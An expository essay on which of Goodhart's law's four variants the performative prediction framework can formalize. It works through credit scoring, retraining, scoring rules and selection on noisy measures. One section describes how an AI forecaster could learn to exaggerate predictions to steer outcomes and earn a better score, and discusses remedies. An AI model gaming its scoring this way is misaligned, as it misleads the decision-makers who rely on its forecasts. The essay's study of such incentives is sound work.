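# Which Goodhart effects performative prediction formalizes and which it misses

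## Goodhart's law in four variants, and predictions that change their own data

A lender that grants loans by credit score gives applicants a reason to change whatever goes into the score. Some start paying their bills on time and become safer borrowers. Others learn which entries raise the score and change those, but remain as likely to default as before. Either way, the lender's next applicants differ from the people whose records it used to build the score, partly because of the score itself.

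Field experiments have found both responses. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) studied more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. Those who received a message that they could look up their FICO score, a standard credit score, paid late less often and ended up with higher scores. This is a case of improvement, since the scores rose because the borrowers became better risks.

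Gaming is the other case, where the score rises and the risk stays the same. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app in Kenya that imitated "digital credit" products, which set loan limits from the way people use their phones. The app paid participants up to 1,000 shillings if its algorithm classified them from their calls and texts as, for example, high earners. When the researchers disclosed the formula, the performance of standard prediction rules fell by 23%, compared with 9.3% for rules fitted with manipulation in mind. The app lent no money, so these figures show how well a rule predicts income or intelligence under gaming, but give little evidence of how many loans would go bad. An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported that several digital lenders had restricted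 lending after borrowers manipulated their scores.

Some behaviours are much easier to fake than others. The cost estimates in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) imply that a given reward per action changes the number of texts a person sends about fourteen times as much as it changes the number of calls.

Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's aside in 1975, holds that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Performative prediction, which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2020, is a mathematical framework for predictive models whose deployment changes the data later used to judge them. Because Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, the framework can't be assumed to formalize all of it. Which mechanisms can it represent? Can it distinguish them and predict how large each effect will be?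 The framework's main results also assume that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data, but a capable optimizer may respond to a small change with a large one.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, presented the paper containing his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year. In his wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was thinking of the early 1970s, when central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked.

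In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He attributed the effect to people changing their behaviour to meet the target when they come under a new form of control. He added that the authorities, having set a target, also have an incentive to show that they met it. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

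None of these wordings specifies a cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes. In its set-up, a regulator (whoever does the controlling) cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M. Both are functions of the state of the world, s. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing M weakens the relation between M and G.

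Regressional Goodhart is the effect in which selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in the measure. The simple model is

M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has lucky noise, so on average G falls short of M. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four and as unavoidable, since any inexact measure has some error to select for. It is also fairly harmless when it occurs alone: a higher M still goes with a higher expected G.

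Extremal Goodhart is the effect in which selection pushes M into a region where its old relation to G no longer holds. It has two sub-cases. In the first, model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relation that is accurate enough in the range of the available data. The model is

M = G(s) + G′(s),

with G′ standing for the error that the simplification leaves. If the regulator fits a low-degree polynomial to a more complicated curve, the missing terms may be too small to notice in the observed range and large outside it, which is where selection on M leads.

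The second sub-case is a change in regime. Here the relation itself differs on the two sides of a boundary a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. Under model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, and enough careful observation in the ordinary range could in principle uncover it, but under a change in regime, no amount of data from below the threshold a reveals y.

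In both variants so far the regulator only selects among states that already exist. Causal Goodhart is the effect in which the regulator intervenes to raise M and the intervention breaks the link between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene:

- on a shared cause of M and G. A teacher drills general test-taking skill, which had made students do well on two different tests. With that skill now equal for everyone, the scores on the two tests correlate less than before.
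- on an intermediate step, where G affects X and X affects M. If the regulator fixes X directly, M no longer carries any information about G.
- on the measure itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator has misunderstood nothing. Someone who builds windmills where the wind is strong may have a perfect model of the wind, but enough windmills will still slow it down. Unlike the first two variants, causal Goodhart disappears if the regulator only selects cases where M is already high and does nothing to raise it.

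Adversarial Goodhart is the effect in which another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. One form takes its name from Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that indicators used for social decisions attract "corruption pressures". Write R for the regulator and A for the agent. The model is

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

The agent sees which measure the regulator has chosen and then picks its own. Suppose that X averages zero and is independent of both goals. The agent's measure, M_A, is then uncorrelated with its goal, G_A, over all states. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, in which X tends to be positive, and among those states a high M_A goes with a high G_A. By selecting on M_A beforehand, the agent makes the regulator's selection favour states with a high G_A.

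The other form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The regulator adds an incentive, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M_R. In a normal cobra effect, the agent increases another cause of M, such as snake breeding, that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects harder on M without changing the causal structure, which worsens the regressional effect or causes the extremal one.

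Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart describe how the link between M and G fails, while adversarial Goodhart describes who makes it fail, and that agent has to use one of the other three mechanisms. For example, an applicant who games a credit score produces an effect that is both adversarial and causal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a later attempt at a general definition, credits the taxonomy with separating the cases but says it does not fully formalise the problem. That seems fair, because the simple models show that each mechanism exists but give no general rule for the size of the damage.

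### Data that depend on the model

In ordinary supervised learning, a researcher collects pairs z = (x, y) of features and outcomes and chooses the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss ℓ(z; θ), which measures how wrong a prediction is. The researcher assumes that future data will come from the same distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its central concept is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

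"Performative Prediction" opens with the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the outcome y changes even though the features x don't and nobody is gaming the model. Applicants who open or close credit lines purely to lower their predicted risk change x but not y. This behavior is studied as strategic classification. The distribution map covers both cases because it describes only the resulting data, not why they changed. It also has no memory, so deploying the same model again always gives the same distribution.

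With the data now dependent on θ, the natural test of a model is its loss on the data that it brings about. This is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of all models on the data it induces, so a bank that refitted its model to fresh data would get the same model back. Neither property implies the other. Stability compares all models on the data that one model induces, while optimality compares models by the loss each has on the data it induces itself.

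That makes stability much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the bank can collect data under its present model and see whether any other model fits that data better. To check optimality, it would need to know what the data would look like under every model it has not deployed. In a review, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, nothing the bank observes contradicts its model, even though a better model may exist.

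Stability has a precursor in economics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The argument depends on continuity, and performative prediction relies on a similar assumption.

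What institutions usually do when their data drift is retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version repeated risk minimization:

θ_{t+1} = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_t).

Stable models are exactly the ones that this step leaves unchanged.

Their example of a biased coin shows how the definitions differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the predictor estimates the chance of heads as ½ + θX, with squared error as the loss. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μX is a bias the coin would have anyway and εθX is the part the prediction adds. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, someone who ignored the feedback would choose θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the bias to 0.24, so the next fit gives θ = 0.24. The following fits give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

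The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33, which overstates the coin's actual bias under this model, about 0.27. Its expected squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two influences at work here. If φ is the current model and θ a candidate to replace it, then

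PR(θ) = [loss of θ on D(φ)] + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

They call lowering the first bracket "learning" and lowering the second "steering". In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one worsens the fit to the existing data by about 0.007 but gains about 0.011 from the change in the data. The calculation does not measure whether a more lopsided coin benefits anyone.

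### Sensitivity and the two main theorems

Without some limit on how violently D(θ) can react, nothing general follows about retraining. The limit that Perdomo and colleagues chose is ε-sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W1 is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth of the same total weight, W1 is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the average distance it travels. The distribution of test scores moves by 0.1 if every applicant raises their score by 0.1 points, and also if one applicant in ten raises it by a full point and the rest do nothing. The sensitivity ε therefore caps total movement per unit of change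 in the model, and it does not distinguish a small shift by everyone from a large shift by a few. When ε = 0, the data do not depend on the model and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

Three more constants describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ, so a model at distance d from the best one has an excess loss of at least (γ/2)d². Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point or the model moves. L limits how fast the loss can change when a data point moves and the model stays fixed.

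The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns retraining. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and if

ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a stable model, and there is only one. The distance to it shrinks at least by the factor εβ/γ in every round.

If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, its average slope then shifts by at most βεd. Because the loss is also strongly convex, this shift moves the best-fitting model by at most βεd/γ. So two models that start a distance d apart are at most (εβ/γ)d apart after one round of retraining. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, and the gap to the stable model shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

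Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is dropped. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. Unless it starts at 0, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, even though 0 is a stable model. If the outcome jumps at some value of θ, no finite ε bounds its sensitivity to θ, which matters a great deal when capable agents are responding to the model.

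The closeness theorem connects the two kinds of good model. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data move, and the map is ε-sensitive, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d². Switching to the data that the optimal model produces can lower its loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, (γ/2)d² cannot exceed Lεd, so d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

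This means that if ε is small, a lender that retrains out of habit ends up near the optimum. The lender cannot easily search for the optimum directly, because the performative risk may be non-convex even when every condition of the convergence theorem holds. The bound can be loose, though. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the true gap is about 0.08.

### A noisy test score

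In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) count two of their examples as instances of Goodhart's law. One is the gaming of credit models, and the other is a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home predicts a student's success. But they deny that performative prediction is "merely a re-packaging" of Goodhart's law. Their counterexample is a navigation system that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. When so many drivers take the route that it stops being the fastest, the prediction has changed the data without anyone manipulating a measure.

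The example shows that performativity is wider than gaming. It is weaker as an argument about Goodhart's law in general, at least on Manheim and Garrabrant's reading, in which only the adversarial variant needs a second agent. In their example of windmills that slow the wind, no one manipulates a measure either. How much the framework adds or leaves out has to be settled separately for each variant.

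A small example is enough to put the two vocabularies side by side. Let G be a person's quality, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. A test gives the score

M = G + noise,

where the noise is independent of G and also has mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variation in scores is thus real and half is luck, and the correlation between M and G is about 0.71. Someone who wants to predict G from M with a rule of the form θM has an expected squared error of

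(1 − θ)² + θ².

The first term is the error from shrinking the real differences between people too much, and the second is the error from noise left in the prediction. The sum is smallest at θ = ½, where it equals ½, so the best linear prediction of G is M/2. For example, a person who scores 2 has a predicted quality of 1. If G and the noise are both normal, M/2 is also the average quality of people with score M.

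In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, x is the score M, y is the quality G, and the model is the slope θ. If nobody reacts to the slope, D(θ) is the same distribution for every θ, so ε is 0 and θ = ½ is both stable and optimal.

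## Which quantity is the measure and which is the goal

In the noisy test, the measure and the goal were easy to tell apart because the data included the person's quality G as the outcome y. Institutions often have no such record. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues consists of data, a model and a loss, with no separate symbol for what the institution wants. To look for Goodhart's law in it, we first have to decide which quantity is the measure M, and there are at least four candidates.

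### Four readings of "the measure"

| The measure | The goal | Where the goal appears in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| A feature x that people can change | The quality that the feature used to indicate | In y, if someone records that quality |
| The score that the model outputs | A good result among the people with high scores | In y, on the same condition |
| The recorded label y | Whatever y stands in for | Nowhere |
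| The loss | Honest forecasts, or good outcomes | Honesty follows from D(θ); good outcomes appear only if y records them |

On the first reading, the measure M is a feature. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys books to make its home resemble that of a successful student. M is the number of books, and G is the student's later success. Both belong to the pair (x, y), so a university can eventually see in D(θ) that books have stopped predicting success. Most research on gaming uses this reading.

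A lender that approves everyone above a cutoff acts on the model's score, much like Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator with its threshold. The score is then the measure, and the goal is still repayment. But the lender designs the score itself and changes it each time it retrains the model. A feature can therefore stop predicting repayment while the score keeps most of its predictive power, because the retrained model gives that feature less weight.

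The measure and the goal are harder to identify when the recorded label is only a proxy for the goal. Police records contain arrests rather than crimes, and an insurer's records contain the cost of care rather than medical need. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a video platform that predicts watch time because it cannot directly observe the monetary value of showing a channel to a viewer.

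Suppose that two districts have 100 burglaries each. The police make an arrest for one burglary in ten, or for three in ten where they patrol heavily. If they send extra patrols to district A because a model predicts more arrests there, they will record 30 arrests in A and 10 in B. The forecast was right, and a model retrained on these records will again predict more arrests in A, but no one could tell from the records that the two districts have the same amount of crime.

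The measure can also be the loss. If an employer judges a forecaster by accuracy, the forecaster optimizes accuracy, and the goal G depends on what the forecast is for. The goal may be honesty, meaning that the announced probability matches the event's probability after the announcement, or it may be a good outcome, such as a patient's survival.

### What it takes to formalize a variant

A formalization should do more than supply notation for writing an example down. To formalize a variant of Goodhart's law, the framework has to meet three requirements:

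- It must represent the effect. There must be a distribution map and a loss for which optimizing M weakens the relation between M and G.
- It must distinguish the mechanism from the others. If two mechanisms call for different remedies, some quantity in the framework must differ between them.
- It must predict the size of the effect. Constants such as ε should indicate how much of the goal the institution loses, as well as how far the data move.

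The distribution map is so general that the first requirement is usually easy to meet, provided G is somewhere in the data, but the other two requirements are harder to meet.

### Accuracy as the measure

Accuracy fits the framework best of the four, since performative risk is simply the inaccuracy of a model on its own data. Suppose an event has a true chance p and a forecaster announces the chance f. The expected squared error is

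p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The first term is the variance of the event, which is largest when p is ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. The second is the error in the forecast. In ordinary forecasting p is fixed, so the only way to lower the total is to bring f closer to p. Once the forecast affects p, the forecaster can also lower the total by making the event easier to predict.

The biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, again with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, illustrates both terms. The table covers x = +1, and the case x = −1 is symmetric.

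| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads | True chance of heads | p(1 − p) | (p − f)² | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback ignored | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.179 | 0.004 | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast matches the true chance, while the optimal model forecasts 83% where the true chance is 77%. This exaggeration adds 0.004 to the optimal model's risk, but it also makes the coin more lopsided, which lowers the risk by 0.009. These two numbers differ from the learning and steering terms given earlier because those compare the models on the old data. If the feedback ran the other way, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model would understate the bias, forecasting 64% where the true chance was 67%, because a bolder forecast would make the coin fairer.

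While p is fixed, accuracy and honesty differ only by a constant, so improving one improves the other. But when p depends on the model, the most accurate model is no longer the most honest one. If honesty is the goal, this is a Goodhart effect, and the framework represents it exactly, with one term for how poor the forecast is and another for how hard the event is to predict.

An honest forecast can have the highest possible risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is always one percentage point away from the announced chance, on the side towards ½. A forecaster who alternates at random between ½ and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, which means that events happen about as often as announced. Yet the expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can do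 here. Announcing either 0 or 1 misstates the chance by one percentage point but has an expected squared error of only 0.01, even though announcing 0 nearly prevents the event and announcing 1 nearly guarantees it.

Plain retraining ends at the honest 75%. The exaggeration arises only when a forecaster takes their own influence into account, or when a process selects for the same result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an AI model could come to exaggerate in this way without anyone intending it. The model may search among possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets may keep the models that happen to score well. A model trained only on historical data may also behave differently once it can affect the outcome.

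### Paying forecasters who influence the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the highest expected score when forecasts do not affect events. Squared error with its sign reversed is strictly proper.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when forecasts influence outcomes. For any strictly proper rule, there is a case with exactly one honest forecast in which some dishonest forecast has a higher expected score. If the response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a chance of 0 or 1.

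They also bounded the size of the error. With squared-error scoring and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L times its distance from ½, where L is the most the true chance can move per unit of change in the announced chance. In the coin example this bound is 0.2 × 0.333, or about 6.7 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between the announced 83.3% and the true 76.7%. Their bound on the distance from the honest forecast, 0.083, is also exact here. The general closeness theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gave a bound of 0.4 for the same distance.

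The bound based on L alone predicts the distance between the announced and true probabilities less accurately when there are more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes. The distance averaged 0.10, and the bound exceeded it by 0.40 on average.

A better scoring rule helps only a little. With two outcomes, some rule can make the error as small as desired, but only if the penalty for a given mistake varies enormously with the true probability. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of two-outcome forecasts that also includes audits.

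Another idea is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for each action the decision-maker might take. If the forecast affects the event only through the chosen action, the chance of the event given that action no longer depends on the forecast. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the decision-maker wants an event to happen, and its true chance is 50% under one action and 25% under the other. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, so the false claim is never tested and the expected error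 falls to 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues proved that in general settings of this kind, no ordinary scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy unless it gives the same score whatever happens. In one of their remedies, the decision-maker estimates the variance p(1 − p) from repeated outcomes and subtracts it from the score, so that only the error (p − f)² counts and easier questions no longer earn better scores. This would reverse the ranking in the coin example, where the stable model would score 0 and the optimal model 0.004. The remedy requires at least two observations for every action that occurs, so it does not work for one-off decisions.

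Hudson's remedy is to have two or more forecasters compete on the same questions, with each receiving their own score minus the average score of the others. An easier question raises everyone's score equally, so the increase cancels out. With a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all forecasts about that action are honest. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, a strong assumption for the hard questions where advice would be most useful. In toy experiments, training on this objective could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

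### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

These remedies restore honesty, but an honest forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The variance p(1 − p) is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so squared error ranks these two forecasts as equally good, even though a run is unlikely in one case and likely in the other. With retraining, the result would depend on the starting forecast. A newspaper that started at 55% and kept correcting its forecast would end at 10%, and one that started at 65% would end at 90%.

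In a medical version of this problem, an accurate forecast is also harmful. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least.

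The example has no numbers, but made-up ones can show how it looks in the framework. Suppose that half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast tumours, and 50% of them survive with treatment and 30% without it. At first the hospital treats everyone, and 55% of all patients survive. It then fits its model and treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 55%, and overall survival falls to 45%.

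By the usual standards the model has improved. Its AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the survival gap between patients with fast tumours and the other patients has grown. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. After retraining, the model predicts survival rates of 30% and 60% for the two groups, and both predictions are correct. The hospital makes the same decisions as before, so the model is stable. It is also performatively optimal for squared error, because withholding treatment makes the deaths of patients with fast tumours easier to predict. Its risk is 0.225, compared with 0.245 for an accurate model when everyone received treatment.

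Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen under ordinary conditions. In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. Their setup is deliberately simple, with a single binary feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

A second theorem is that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the first model does not remain calibrated, because it predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% of those patients survive. This discrepancy is a warning sign, and retraining removes it.

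Conversely, a fall in accuracy can be good news. If a school uses a model to find pupils who are likely to drop out, and its help works, the predictions will look wrong. In the simple set-up of van Amsterdam and colleagues, one can tell harm from benefit by the change in AUC if one also knows whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. For a desirable outcome, a rise in AUC means harm if everyone used to receive treatment, and benefit if no one did. For real deployments, they recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

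### How far a forecaster can steer

A forecaster with no influence cannot profit from steering. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner quantify this influence as performative power:

P = the largest average change in people's data that any action available to the firm would cause.

Whereas the sensitivity ε is a rate, performative power is a total, which starts from the present situation and counts only what the firm could actually do. Hardt and colleagues showed that if θ_SL is the model that best fits the present data, then

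PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_optimal) + 4LP,

where L again limits how fast the loss changes when a data point moves. A firm with little power therefore gains almost nothing by steering and may as well learn from the data it has.

The bound is not very informative when the power is not small. In the coin example, the largest available change from the stable model is to θ = 1, which raises the true chance of heads from 75% to 90% when x = +1. At least 15 tosses in 100 then come out differently. If exactly 15 do, P is 0.15, and with L = 2 the bound on the gain is 1.2, nearly 300 times the actual gain of 0.004.

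The concept is more useful for explaining who can steer people's behavior. In a model of people who adapt to a firm's predictions, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopolist has considerable power, because people will accept any burden up to the full value of the service to them. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have no such power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern had already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones.

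Performative power does not depend on the firm's objective, so an investigator can estimate it without knowing that objective. For the same reason, it does not show whether the steering is good or bad. The video platform could use the same power to steer viewers toward addictive videos or away from them.

### Putting welfare into the loss

A defender of the framework can reply that the definition of performative risk allows any loss, not only squared error. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, contrast squared error with the loss 1 − y, which counts bad outcomes and does not depend on the prediction. In the radiotherapy example, with y = 1 for survival, this loss is 0.45 when the hospital treats everyone and 0.55 when it follows the model, so the performatively optimal policy is now to treat everyone, which saves more patients.

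This reply is good but incomplete. The harm in the example came from the choice of loss, and the distribution map could represent that harm. But the new loss has different data requirements.

With the loss 1 − y, every model has the same loss on a fixed set of data, because the prediction does not appear in the formula. Every model is therefore stable, and retraining gives no reason to prefer one over another. The loss also has no curvature in θ, so neither of the two main theorems applies. The models' losses differ only through steering, and to measure that difference the hospital must know what would happen under decisions it is not making. Once it stops treating fast tumours, its new records contain no treated patients who have them.

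Kim and Perdomo solve this for cases where decisions change the outcomes but not the features. They assume records of each person's features, the decision made and the true outcome, with the decisions assigned at random. A single predictor learned from such records can give nearly optimal decisions for many losses at once, even losses with opposite aims. Their result does not cover strategic classification, where people change their features in response to decisions. Random assignment may also be hard to justify when one of the decisions is to withhold a treatment that works.

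Without randomization, an institution should at least record which predictions it issued. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if the prediction is a deterministic, continuous function of the features, even this data may not be enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

Someone also has to decide what counts as welfare. Boeken and colleagues discuss paying the forecaster according to the decision-maker's own utility, which gives the forecaster an incentive to bring about the best action. This alone doesn't rule out false forecasts that lead to the same action. Hudson objects that people often struggle to write down their utility function, and that an outcome may change what they want or their ability to report it honestly.

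The loss can only use quantities that are in the data. If the goal is not among them, two situations can produce identical records and identical risks but differ in how well they meet the goal. This problem comes up again with causal Goodhart. The hospital's new loss has this weakness because palliative radiotherapy is meant to relieve symptoms, and a record of who survived for six months contains no information about pain.

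## Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy measure

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high measure also selects for its error, and it does not require anyone to react to the measure. A university that admits applicants by the test score M = G + noise will select partly for noise even if no applicant ever learns how the test is used. The full effect is therefore present even when ε is 0 and the data do not respond to the model.

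### The top 1%

Let G and the noise again be normal and independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the university admits the top 1% of applicants, those who score above 3.29. The top 1% of any normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is about 1.41, so the admitted students have an average score of 3.77. Half of the variance in scores comes from noise, so their average quality G is only 1.88, and the other half of their average score is noise.

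This can hurt the university in two ways. If it takes the scores at face value, it expects an average quality of 3.77 and gets 1.88. It also gets lower quality than it would have by selecting on G itself, since the top 1% by G would have averaged 2.67. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for treatments chosen from randomized experiments, separating the overestimate of the chosen treatment from the regret at not having chosen the best one.

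Minimizing the loss removes the disappointment. The best prediction of G is M/2, which correctly gives 1.88 for the admitted group. Animal breeders have long used the same correction, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected animals exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that is inherited, and R is the gain in the next generation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the equation to language-model systems that keep adopting whichever change to themselves scores best. The bias can be worse there, because most proposed changes may be harmful. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 and the test has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The change passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, it looks like an improvement of about 0.5 on average.

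The university doesn't need to adjust the prediction M/2 further for having picked the highest scorers. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, whether the university drew her name at random or found it at the top of the list. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) attributes this observation to the statistician Philip Dawid, who called it a selection paradox. The prediction is only right if the university's assumptions about the population are right. If the university wrongly believed that the noise had a variance of only 0.5, it would use a slope of 2/3 and expect an average quality of 2.51.

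Halving every score does not recover the lost value, because the ranking stays the same and the university admits the same people. With normal distributions, the ratio of 1.88 to 2.67 equals the correlation between M and G, which is 0.71, so the university loses 29% of the quality it could have had, however selective it is.

In this framework, the expected squared error of the best-fitting model predicts this loss, but ε does not. That error equals one minus the squared correlation, which gives ½ here. A second, independent test of the same kind would lower the error to ⅓ and raise the average quality of the top 1% to 2.18. No choice of θ can achieve this improvement without a better measure.

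### Selection written as a distribution map

One could object that selection is itself performative, because the university sees later results only for the students it admits, so its model determines its next training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, counts this kind of dependence as a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) expresses it as a distribution map that draws people from the population and keeps only those whose score under the deployed model reaches a threshold.

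To test the objection, let D(θ) be the admitted group:

| | All applicants | Top 1% by M |
|---|---|---|
| Average M | 0 | 3.77 |
| Average G | 0 | 1.88 |
| Correlation between M and G | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Best slope θ | ½ | ½ |
| Expected squared error of M/2 | ½ | ½ |

The correlation has fallen by more than half, which is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. But selecting on M only removes people with low scores, so the average quality of people with a given score is still M/2. Retraining on the admitted students therefore returns the same model with the same expected loss. The map can represent the weaker correlation, but neither stability nor performative risk reflects it.

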